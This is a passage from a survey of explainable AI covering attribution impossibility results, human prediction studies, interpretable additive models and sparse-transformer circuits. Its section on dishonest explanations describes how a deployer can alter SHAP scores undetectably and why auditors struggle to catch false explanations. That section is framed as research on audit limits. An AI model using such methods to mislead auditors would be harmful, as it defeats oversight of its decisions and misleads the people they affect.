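Experiments on trained networks in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) give some idea of how often an input's score reveals what happens when that input changes slightly. An applicant needs to know this to decide whether to raise or lower an input, and an engineer needs it to find out whether a model depends on an irrelevant detail, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

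Their theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Because the scores from both methods add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, they can mislead about the effect of changing an input. In a model with one input, the SHAP score is the output minus the average output. If the output rises and then falls as the input increases, an applicant past the peak whose output is still above average gets a positive score, although raising the input would lower the output.

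Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with any given combination of score and behaviour near the applicant. In the worst case, a user who relies on the score therefore does no better than guessing. The proof assumes that the class can represent certain simple piecewise linear functions, as moderately large neural networks can, and that the baseline includes values outside the region near the applicant. The result does not apply to linear models, for which these methods give the right answer.

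Ordinary training might still avoid the worst cases, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They compared the scores with how the networks behaved when an input changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, all the methods performed about as well as guessing. The researchers suspect that the tabular networks had learned fairly simple functions, which would fit Günther and colleagues' conjecture.

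Running the model repeatedly is more reliable if there is a known limit on how fast its output can change as its inputs change. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of input, and an engineer wants to know whether a 5% change in an input can move the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula implies that five random tests detect such a dependence about 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm if the output does not change at all. The researchers estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a dependence on ten inputs that may vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, over 90% of the time. The method therefore suits an engineer who can run the model freely better than an applicant who gets one letter.

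People also use these scores to rank inputs by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If income and credit limit carry nearly the same information, one good model may rely on income and another on credit limit. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the lender retrains, while a ranking that never changes must either misdescribe one of the models or leave the two inputs unranked. The computer-checked proof assumes only that such equally good but conflicting models exist, which is called the Rashomon property. The result matters most to people who want to learn which inputs are important in general, since someone who cares about one fixed model doesn't need stability across models.

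### Dishonest explanations and audits

These results hold even when no one cheats, but a company that screens job applicants has an interest in looking fair and controls both the model and the program that explains it. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) describes a deceiver who can replace an honest model, alter some of its decisions or change the relevance scores. The deceiver exploits the recipient's trust in a standard method such as LIME or SHAP.

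Such a deceiver can exploit SHAP because SHAP runs the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. If a form asks for both age and year of birth, for example, SHAP will combine one applicant's age with another's year of birth. Günther and colleagues study a case in which two inputs are always equal. They show that, for a class of step functions, one can change the SHAP values by changing only the outputs for impossible combinations. Because every output on real data stays the same, an audit of actual decisions would not detect the change.

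In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether outsiders could catch false explanations by pooling them. They treat a local explanation as a region around a case and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions in that region. To check the explanation, an auditor needs other cases from the same region. The number of cases required is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the data in the smallest region, so regions that each contain one case in a thousand need far fewer cases to audit than regions that each contain one in a billion.

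Tiny regions are hard to avoid when there are many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three nested spheres, with a model that gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. For a case on the outer sphere, a linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one case in a billion. They expect explanations of images to be similarly local, but think anchors can be audited on tables with few inputs.

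Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who receives randomly drawn cases with their decisions and explanations, but cannot choose cases or inspect the model. They conclude that groups of users cannot verify these explanations and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Their analysis does not cover SHAP, because its scores do not correspond to a definite region. They also warn that an explanation can match the model locally and mislead in some other way.

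*XAudit* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, but for an easier problem. The auditor chooses which cases to ask about and uses the explanations to check whether the model is sensitive to a particular input. The paper analyzes linear classifiers and decision trees, and finds counterfactuals extremely helpful. For a linear classifier, the nearest counterfactual lies perpendicular to the decision boundary, so one exact counterfactual reveals the relative size of every weight. An auditor could then tell whether an applicant's sex had a weight of zero, but only if they already knew that the classifier was linear and could trust the counterfactual.

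### Debugging and guarantees

Günther and colleagues still accept local explanations as heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional unjustified conclusion may do little harm. If an explanation suggests that a model relies on a watermark, an engineer can remove the watermark and check. A rejected applicant usually cannot run such a test, and may spend a year acting on a wrong explanation.

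The value of an explanation also depends on what the person could do without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed two studies in which people classified texts with an AI's help. Explanations reliably improved decisions about whether hotel reviews were deceptive. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, most explanations offered almost nothing beyond what people could already get from the text. These results concern decisions about the texts, which people can improve without learning how the model works.

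For people who need to rely on an explanation, Günther and colleagues propose adding a guarantee of stability, which would give a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. In the one-input example, a user who learned that the slope was 0.5 and changed by at most 0.1 per unit over the next unit could again place the output between 0.65 and 0.75. This works even if the model is highly irregular outside that radius. But the lender would have to compute the limit correctly, and an applicant who distrusts the lender's slope has no better reason to trust its limit. An auditor with access to the model might be able to certify the limit.

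The theorems apply to tabular data and local explanations. Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future work. Their results also don't cover research on a network's internal circuits, because researchers who study those have much more information than one output and a summary of it.

### Explanations as idealisations

Philosophers have defended explanations after the fact against the charge that they are false. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that critics call these explanations "fool's gold" and say they rationalise outputs to put users at ease. The critics cite a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. Rudin, one of the critics, argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong because it differs from the model.

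Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science does not demand strict truth either. Scientists deliberately distort their models, for instance by ignoring friction, and still learn from them. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also relaxes the requirement that explanations be true, and argues that approximate models are the best way to understand a complicated model. According to *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a simple explanatory model can serve as an idealised representation of the black box when things go well.

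Defending explanations as idealisations answers the complaint that any simplification is a falsehood. Weld and Bansal similarly noted that a complete trace of a network with millions of units would be accurate but far too complex to understand. But a physicist who ignores air resistance knows that this is safe for a dropped stone and unsafe for a feather. A user of a local explanation also needs to know where the simplification holds, and the explanation does not provide this knowledge when the class of functions is unrestricted. The defence is therefore strongest when the explanation comes with something like a stability guarantee, or when the user can test it.

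Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not establish how the world works, because a model can predict outcomes accurately without relying on the processes that produce them. For example, a faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that asthma lowers the actual risk. Oh and Jin allow that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, but researchers need outside evidence, such as established theory or an experiment, even to treat those hypotheses as serious candidates.

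## Experiments on whether people can predict a system

Günther and colleagues' theorems describe what someone can deduce with certainty from an explanation. People usually act with less certainty, on a theory of what the system does that they form by watching it for a while. Psychologists call this theory a mental model. Researchers can test it by hiding the system's next output and asking the person to predict it.

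*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,250 people in this way on 25 algorithms that rank a social media feed, to find out whether people can predict an algorithm whose workings are far too complicated to follow.

### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

The feeds contained political posts from Twitter/X and showed each post's text, date, and numbers of likes, views, replies and retweets. The researchers assigned each participant one algorithm at random without explaining how it worked. In the exposure phase, participants spent at least a minute studying a feed with six posts that the algorithm ranked very high and six that it ranked very low, and they could add more posts. In the training phase, they saw ten pairs of new posts, chose the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were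 right. The test phase had thirty more pairs and no feedback. Guessing would get 50% right on average.

Popowski and colleagues expected people to do well only if the algorithm was available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if its concept readily comes to mind for someone looking at the feed. It is compact if people can treat what it does as a single idea, even one with several ingredients, such as "engagement". It is aligned if the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way, for example by agreeing on which posts are toxic. "Aligned" here does not refer to whether an AI system has good values. The criteria correspond to three steps in forming a mental model. A person has to notice what the system responds to, combine those observations into one theory, and get the same answer as the system when applying it.

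The researchers decided which criteria each algorithm met. Five of the 25 show the range:

| The feed ranks posts by | Available | Compact | Aligned | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number of likes | yes | yes | yes | about 80% or more |
| GPT-4o's rating of how factual the post sounds | yes | yes | yes | about 80% or more |
| commas as a share of all punctuation | no | yes | yes | about 60% or less |
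| likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views | yes | no | yes | about 60% or less |
| a less accurate model's rating of how caring the post is | yes | yes | no | about 60% or less |

On average, participants were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% of the time for the other twenty. The lowest score among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the twenty was 61.6%.

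The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model far too large for anyone to trace, to rate from 0 to 1 how far a post reported events rather than interpreting them from a particular viewpoint. People could predict the resulting feed because they draw much the same distinction themselves. A few lines of code can rank posts by their share of commas, but hardly anyone who looks at political posts thinks of them. As with the odd-or-even tree, a short rule helps people predict a system only if they think of the right concept.

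Finding the rule was much harder than applying it. Participants whose theory completely matched the algorithm were right 97.5% of the time, but only 133 of the 1,250 had a theory that matched completely or closely, and 125 of those had looked at one of the five feeds that met every criterion. Participants who had been told about the commas could have counted them. The comma result therefore applies to people who can only observe a system's behaviour, as is usually the case for search engine users.

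### Why two criteria were not enough

If each criterion helped by itself, people should have predicted an algorithm that met two of them better than one that met none. The researchers checked this with a regression that had a term for each criterion, each pair, and all three together (a three-way interaction). Only the three-way term was statistically significant. Its coefficient of 1.826 means that it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 6.2. Without this term, the fitted odds for an algorithm that met all three criteria would be about 1.3 to 1, or 57% correct. With it, they are about 8.4 to 1, or 89% correct for a typical participant.

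This all-or-nothing pattern is partly due to the choice of algorithms. In an earlier version of the experiment, availability and alignment together also helped people do better than chance on a feed that ranked posts by likes divided by views. Many of them had theories that didn't involve this ratio but often gave the same answers. When the researchers chose posts that removed these coincidences, accuracy fell. They then left this feed out of the main experiment, partly because a rule with two ingredients is only borderline compact. Popowski and colleagues accept that all three criteria are matters of degree. They suggest measuring availability, for example, by asking people to list plausible algorithms and counting how often the right ingredients come up.

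Alignment is also very close to what the test measures, because if a person and an algorithm apply a concept the same way, the person will predict correctly almost by definition once they have found it. The experiment is more informative about when people find the concept.

### Correct predictions from wrong theories

About 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right although their theory matched the algorithm barely or not at all. They benefited from correlations among the posts. In the feed ranked by likes, ranking by replies, retweets or views would have given the same answer for every pair, so participants who thought replies determined the ranking lost no accuracy. One participant scored 87% on the feed in the fourth row of the table by putting the shorter post first. Two others scored almost perfectly on a feed ranked by first-person pronouns, although they thought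 it demoted posts 15 to 17 days old.

A theory like this can predict an outcome well without helping anyone change it. Someone who believed that replies determined a post's ranking might arrange for more replies, but the post would stay where it was unless its likes rose too. Similarly, the owner of the bicycle repair shop may correctly predict which existing pages rank above hers and still not know what to change on her own.

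Participants who could not find the rule tended to fall back on familiar ideas. Among those whose feed did not use engagement, 44% thought it did. Others added more factors after each wrong answer, without saying how the factors combined, until their theory was too vague for any single result to disprove. People whose theory was completely wrong answered correctly only 55% of the time.

### Predicting from an explanation

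Participants in the feed experiment had no explanation, but in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people explanations and varied how correct they were. Participants saw wavy curves and had to predict which of two classes an AI would assign to each. The class depended on whether one short stretch contained an added peak or an added valley. Because the rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, participants needed the explanation, a heatmap, to find the right stretch. The researchers simulated the AI, so they could set exactly how much of the heatmap covered that stretch.

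After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without it:

| Heatmap's overlap with the true stretch | Average accuracy | Shortfall from full overlap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – |
| 85% | 62.5% | 0.31 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 0.76 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 0.87 |

The difference between 85% and 100% overlap could be due to chance, but the other two shortfalls are large. At 70% overlap, participants did little better than guessing, even though most of the heatmap was still in the right place. Even perfect heatmaps helped only some of the 51 participants who saw them. One group predicted well and the other stayed near 50%, and only 14 people could name the peaks and valleys as the deciding feature. As in the feed experiment, some people predicted well but described the wrong rule.

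Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations, and the ratings were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This is a problem for Weld and Bansal's interactive explanations, because a user's satisfaction is least informative when the explanation is poor.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used real neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms by six attributes. Their 340 participants predicted the network's output using a linear model, a decision tree or both, which the researchers had fitted to the trained network. The linear model helped more with the wines, and the tree helped more with the mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear. However, participants found the tree harder to remember than to read. They were also worse at changing an attribute to reverse the network's answer than at predicting the answer,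 because they had to reason backwards. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change faces this harder task. Explanations can help with it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* cites a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model would respond to a changed input.

In all these studies, researchers have to separate predicting the model from knowing the right answer. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tests people on an image classifier that identifies birds from their parts. A participant's answer counts as a successful prediction if it matches the species the model chose, even when the model is wrong. Otherwise, someone who simply recognised the bird would seem to understand the model.

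### Visible workings and missed errors

An earlier series of experiments showed that people can become better at predicting a model without becoming better at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Participants used a model with either two inputs or eight, and could see either its workings or only its predictions. The two models' rounded predictions were identical for almost all the apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

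The two-input model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see this formula were the best at estimating what the model would predict. Those who could see the eight-input formula were the worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. But seeing the short formula did not lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, even though their own adjustments made the predictions worse on average.

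The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high because it adds $350,000 for each extra bathroom in a one-bedroom home. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

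In a third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model. This time, seeing the model's workings made no difference to how well people corrected its errors. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments, numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment, and that in this one, estimating the price first had made them look at it properly. Another possibility was that people had earlier stuck too closely to their own estimates of the model's prediction, which were higher for those who could see the formula.

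The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, tested the first idea. It did not ask people to estimate the model's prediction, and it warned half of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the formula again stayed closer to the bad prediction, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, judging from the test statistics. With the warning, there was no significant difference. This result fits the idea of information overload, but it does not show directly that the formula had distracted people, because the warning also told them exactly what to look for.

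The researchers used the same formula to design the unusual apartments. They could see from reading it that it would overprice extra bathrooms, much as a doctor could find the asthma problem by reading the pneumonia model. Visible workings helped people search the model for faults in advance, as engineers and auditors usually do, but hindered people judging one apartment at a time, which is closer to what users usually do. For users, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the workings until someone asks for them, flagging unusual cases, and having people make their own estimate first.

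### Doctors and a model built to be read

The apartment experiments tested lay people. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) also recruited 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology for *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. The researchers studied concept bottleneck models, which compute their output from named concepts.

Each doctor diagnosed ten images of skin conditions. The model listed clinical signs such as "plaque" and "scale" and suggested a diagnosis, which was right for seven of the ten images. A doctor who disagreed about a sign could move a slider and see whether the diagnosis changed. Seven of the doctors made a total of 93 adjustments, of which 14 changed the diagnosis.

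The 104 lay participants played blackjack while a model suggested moves. Some saw only the suggestion, and others also saw concepts such as the total of their cards. A third group could change the concepts, and a fourth also had saliency maps, which are explanations after the fact that mark the most influential parts of an image. Half of the groups used a model that was about 99% accurate in testing, and the other half used one that was about 81% accurate.

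Across the two studies, concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy. People who could change the concepts were about as accurate as those who could only read them. Changing concepts often increased trust in the model, sometimes when it was unwarranted. With only 120 diagnoses, the study of doctors could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The model is wrong on three images out of ten, so agreeing with it more often is not necessarily an improvement.

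The study also cannot show whether designing for understanding helps people more than explaining afterwards, because everyone who saw a saliency map also saw the concepts. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* compares the two approaches directly, but without human readers.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations after the fact help experts notice an AI's errors. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* cites Senoner and colleagues, who found that experts given saliency masks were more likely to follow an AI's accurate predictions and overrule its wrong ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from other clinical research that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give an AI's advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

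Asking experts which explanations they like does not resolve the disagreement. In a study described in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), 63 surgeons and physicians rated clinician-friendly formats higher for trust and usability than raw SHAP charts. Given Baer and colleagues' results, these ratings may be a poor measure of how well the doctors understood the model. Opinions can be more useful when the purpose is to contest a decision. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations under European data protection law. They found SHAP charts confusing and only partly suitable for contesting a decision, though they thought a chart could show customers where to inquire further.

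### Finding a fault and fixing it

Engineers have to do more than predict a system or notice that it is wrong. *Explanations are a Means to an End* distinguishes debugging, which succeeds if the repaired model performs better on new data, from auditing, which succeeds if the auditor identifies the right fault.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, argue that researchers should directly measure whether explanations help people fix bugs. They found that most evaluations of explanations for agents that learn by trial and error rely on ratings, faithfulness or prediction. Some studies do test whether people can find a fault. Olson and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the video game Space Invaders but hid the pixels that showed its ship's position. When non-experts saw how the game would have to differ for the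 agent to act differently, the share who correctly identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. This is one of the largest effects in this literature, but the participants did not have to fix the agent.

Rachum and colleagues have designed a benchmark to measure repair but have not yet published results. A coding agent, which is a language model that can write and run programs, receives a deliberately broken system and one explanation method. It can use the method repeatedly within a budget, and its score depends on how well the repaired system performs. In one test, a fault cuts the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, so the system stays near small treasures instead of crossing the grid. A control condition without an explanation method shows whether the explanations add anything to reading the code and running experiments.

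Coding agents are far cheaper to test than engineers but may not use explanations in the same way. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that when language models stand in for people in prediction studies, they can make predictions without using the explanations at all. An explanation method could then score well or badly for reasons unrelated to how clear its explanations are.

There is less evidence about engineers. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) reports interviews with people who maintain these networks. Some relied more on print statements, structured logs and small tests than on automated tools. One wrote scripts to record the details of every failure in a table. The interviews describe what engineers do now but do not measure whether a readable model or a better explanation would let them repair faults faster.

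### From a feed to a search engine

Popowski and colleagues name search as one of the areas that still need testing. Their task was easier than predicting search results, partly because every pair combined a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, whereas the owner of a page ranked third wants to know how it compares with the page ranked second. Even someone who was right about 85% of all pairs would misorder about seven of the 45 pairs in a list of ten results, and neighbouring results are probably harder to tell apart.

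The feeds also stayed the same throughout the experiment, showed only political posts and did not adapt to the individual. A search engine handles queries on any subject, so someone might predict its results well for bicycle repair shops and badly for medical questions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 25 people that identified three ways to improve people's mental models: removing irrelevant inputs, making errors less random, and simplifying the boundary between one output and another. Removing inputs and simplifying boundaries are unlikely to be practical in a search engine that uses hundreds of signals.

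"The most useful pages come first" is a short, readily available theory of how search works, but it is too vague to decide close cases. It also covers only the ranker. Participants in the experiment could see both posts in every pair, but a search engine's users never see the pages that retrieval left out.

Short experiments may also underestimate what people can learn. Real users have months to form theories and can learn from others about details such as commas, although the system may change in the meantime. Engineers can run as many tests as they like and look inside the system.

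Rare failures are a bigger problem for an auditor. If a ranker fails on one query in a thousand, a random sample of 30 queries has about a 3% chance of including a failure, so a person could pass a 30-query test without knowing the fault exists. Popowski and colleagues note that predicting errors often requires knowing a system's internals, because a concept that describes its normal behaviour may not describe how it behaves when it fails.

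## Performance tests of models built to be readable

Someone who can read a model may find rare failures before they happen, but builders will choose a readable model only if it performs well enough. Both the amount of performance they give up and the share of the finished model that a person can read depend on the task.

### Tables of data

The performance lost by making a model readable is easiest to measure on tables with one row per case, such as a house or a loan applicant. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used additive model for such tables, with a curve for each input and a surface for selected pairs of inputs. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) compares the EBM with LightGBM and the researchers' own model, MJBoost. LightGBM adds up a series of decision trees, each trained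 to correct the errors of the trees before it. The series can contain thousands of trees, too many for anyone to inspect one by one.

| Tasks | Measure | EBM | LightGBM | MJBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 that predict a number | average rank (1 is best) | 2.71 | 1.49 | 1.80 |
| 32 with a yes/no answer | average AUC | 0.895 | 0.894 | 0.893 |
| 11 with three or more classes | average accuracy | 78.2% | 77.2% | 78.9% |

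On the yes/no tasks, using the additive model, EBM, did not lower AUC. LightGBM's probabilities were slightly better on average, but the differences among the three models could be due to chance. On the tasks that predict a number, EBM's typical error was about 22% higher than LightGBM's, judging from how each compared with MJBoost. That figure may overstate how much accuracy an additive model loses, because the researchers tuned LightGBM for each dataset but left EBM on its default settings.

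To find the cause of the gap, they also generated data in which the output depended on several inputs jointly, since EBM has no term for three inputs acting together. When three inputs acted together through an exponential function, EBM's error was 0.206 standard deviations of the output, compared with 0.017 for MJBoost. When the output was the product of five or six inputs that could each be positive or negative, EBM did no better than predicting the average every time, because the positive and negative cases cancel out for any pair of inputs, as in the odd-or-even puzzle. MJBoost's errors were also large, at 0.56 for five inputs and 0.82 for six.

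MJBoost adds up curves for several inputs and then passes the total through another curve, which lets any number of inputs interact. Cheon and colleagues can split the trained model exactly into single-input curves, pair surfaces and a remainder that involves three or more inputs. On the median task that predicts a number, the curves and surfaces accounted for 99.2% of the variance in the model's predictions, and dropping the remainder raised the error by only 4.1%.

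On four of the 35 tasks, however, dropping the remainder multiplied the error by between about 3.5 and 21. The share of variance can also mislead. In a model of the noise from an aircraft wing section, the readable terms reproduced 84% of the variance, yet the error rose from 1.10 to 3.41 decibels without the remainder. An engineer who read only the plots would understand the general trends fairly well but could not predict individual outputs accurately.

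The results for house prices around Seattle are more typical. The dataset has 21,613 sales and 21 inputs. The typical error was $100,600 for LightGBM and $105,300 for EBM, so the readable model's error was less than 5% higher. MJBoost's error was $100,200 for the full model, $104,100 with only the curves and pair surfaces, and $125,100 with the curves alone. The pair surfaces are therefore worth including, and a person can still read them. For example, enlarging a house from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet above ground adds $300,000 to its predicted price in the north of the county and $268,000 in the south.

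Cheon and colleagues did not test neural networks. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons on real-world tabular data and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more inputs, though this advantage narrowed over time. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also describes additive models as competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but weaker when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many inputs.

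Neural networks for tabular data have improved recently, so an additive model that matched boosted trees in older comparisons may still perform worse than recent networks. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 datasets, found that recent networks performed similarly to or better than boosted trees. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a pretrained network called TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

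An EBM may lose some accuracy, but every part of it can be read. Its plots show the whole model, so a doctor or a bank's auditor who has checked them all has checked everything that contributes to a score. This becomes harder as the number of plots grows. The widest table in the benchmark has 116 inputs, which form 6,670 possible pairs. An EBM keeps only some of these pairs, but checking the plots for even a few hundred would be slow.

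### Ranking pages

Ranking pages for a search query adds a difficulty that ordinary tables don't have. Some inputs, such as the query's language, describe the query or the searcher, so they are the same for every candidate page. A curve for such an input adds the same amount to every page's score and can't change the order.

Zhuang and colleagues at Google dealt with this in *Interpretable Ranking with Generalized Additive Models* (2021) by using the query's inputs to set the weight of each page-level curve. For the invented ranker from the first section, leaving out the constant, that gives

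score = w₁ × f₁(match) + w₂ × f₂(links) + w₃ × f₃(age)

where the three weights depend on the query. Suppose a query about today's news gives the age curve a weight of 2, a query about medieval history gives it 0.2, and the other weights stay at 1:

| Page | Match | Links | Age | News query | History query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.70 | 2.98 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
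| C | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 2.00 | 3.08 |

Page A, which is fresh, ranks first for the news query and last for the history query. An engineer can trace the reversal to one weight and one curve.

Zhuang and colleagues' ranker outperformed earlier additive models on three datasets. This comparison does not measure how much worse an additive ranker performs than an unrestricted one. The results on ordinary tables suggest that the gap would depend on how often three or more signals matter jointly. Any neural network that computes the ranker's signals also remains as opaque as before.

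Select-then-rank models work on the text itself. *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking* (Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand, 2023) describes a model in which one network selects a few sentences from a page and a second network scores the page from those sentences alone. The researchers trained the two networks together and reported accuracy competitive with the best unrestricted rankers of the time. If the first network selects four sentences from the bicycle repair shop's page, the owner knows exactly which text the second network used.

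She does not know why the selector chose those four sentences, because it is a neural network that takes the whole page as input. Deleting a sentence it left out could still change the score by changing the selection. The second network is just as opaque, so she can see which sentences it used but not how it computed the score from them. An engineer can use the restriction to decide where to look for a fault, but not to identify the fault.

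Anand and colleagues complained in *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022), a survey of the field, that authors are often vague about how much of a system the label "interpretable by design" covers. The vagueness matters because the label covers different amounts of these two rankers. A reader can follow the additive one from the signals onwards, but in the select-then-rank one can see only the sentences that one opaque network passes to another. Neither ranker covers retrieval. Both also predate the large language models that now re-rank candidates, so their results don't show how much less accurate models with the same restrictions would be than today's rankers.

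### Language models with most weights set to zero

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Most of these models are transformers. For every token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer reads from the list and adds to it. Some layers consist of neurons and others of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to the entire list and one concept may be spread over hundreds of numbers.

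In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from storing a concept in many places at once by giving each neuron only a few connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models.

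The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of parts that could still do the task. A program froze as many parts as possible at their average values while keeping the loss at a target of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that were equally good at predicting code overall. When the researchers instead froze only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply, so the model had no spare copy of the circuit elsewhere.

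One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. **Detect.** Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. The output of one is positive for either kind of mark. The output of the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. **Copy.** An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's output to the current position.
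3. **Predict.** A positive number there raises the probability of a double mark, and a negative number raises the probability of a single one.

The full circuit has 9 connections and 12 nodes, which are the points where a part of the model reads, computes or writes a number. It is enough on its own to do the task almost perfectly. A person can follow it in a minute or two, and it is part of the computation that produces the output.

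Understanding a circuit can reveal which inputs it will get wrong, as a second example shows. Python closes a simple list with one bracket and a list inside a list with two. The circuit marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If the cut-off were 0.15, the circuit would be right for two opening brackets among ten tokens, which average 0.2, and for one, which averages 0.1. But two opening brackets among forty tokens average only 0.05, so it would wrongly predict one closing bracket.

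Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long nested lists would cause this error by diluting the average, and the lists did, even in the full model with nothing frozen. The same method even worked on dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list caused the opposite error, also as predicted. Reading the circuit made it possible to predict these failures, which the participants in the social media experiment could hardly have found by watching ordinary behaviour.

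This account still covers only one of the model's tasks. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 matter only for other inputs, if at all. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. The researchers interpreted three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. They think someone could have found the quotation circuit without knowing the task beforehand, but that this would be difficult for the other two.

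A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the model easier to read but worse at predicting code. Adding more weights while keeping the same number nonzero improves both readability and prediction, but the researchers do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they rule out training a leading language model this way.

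They suggest two other uses. One is to train a series of sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for patterns that may recur in larger systems. The other is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple "bridges" that translate between the two. In a first test, they changed the value that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar change on a different task had a weaker effect. A sparse model used this way explains another model after the fact, so its readability no longer guarantees that the explanation is faithful.

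The researchers also say that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, setting weights to zero would produce accurate circuits that are far too large to follow. Their 20 tasks don't test this, because each has a rule that fits in a sentence.

### Can a person interpret one weight at a time?
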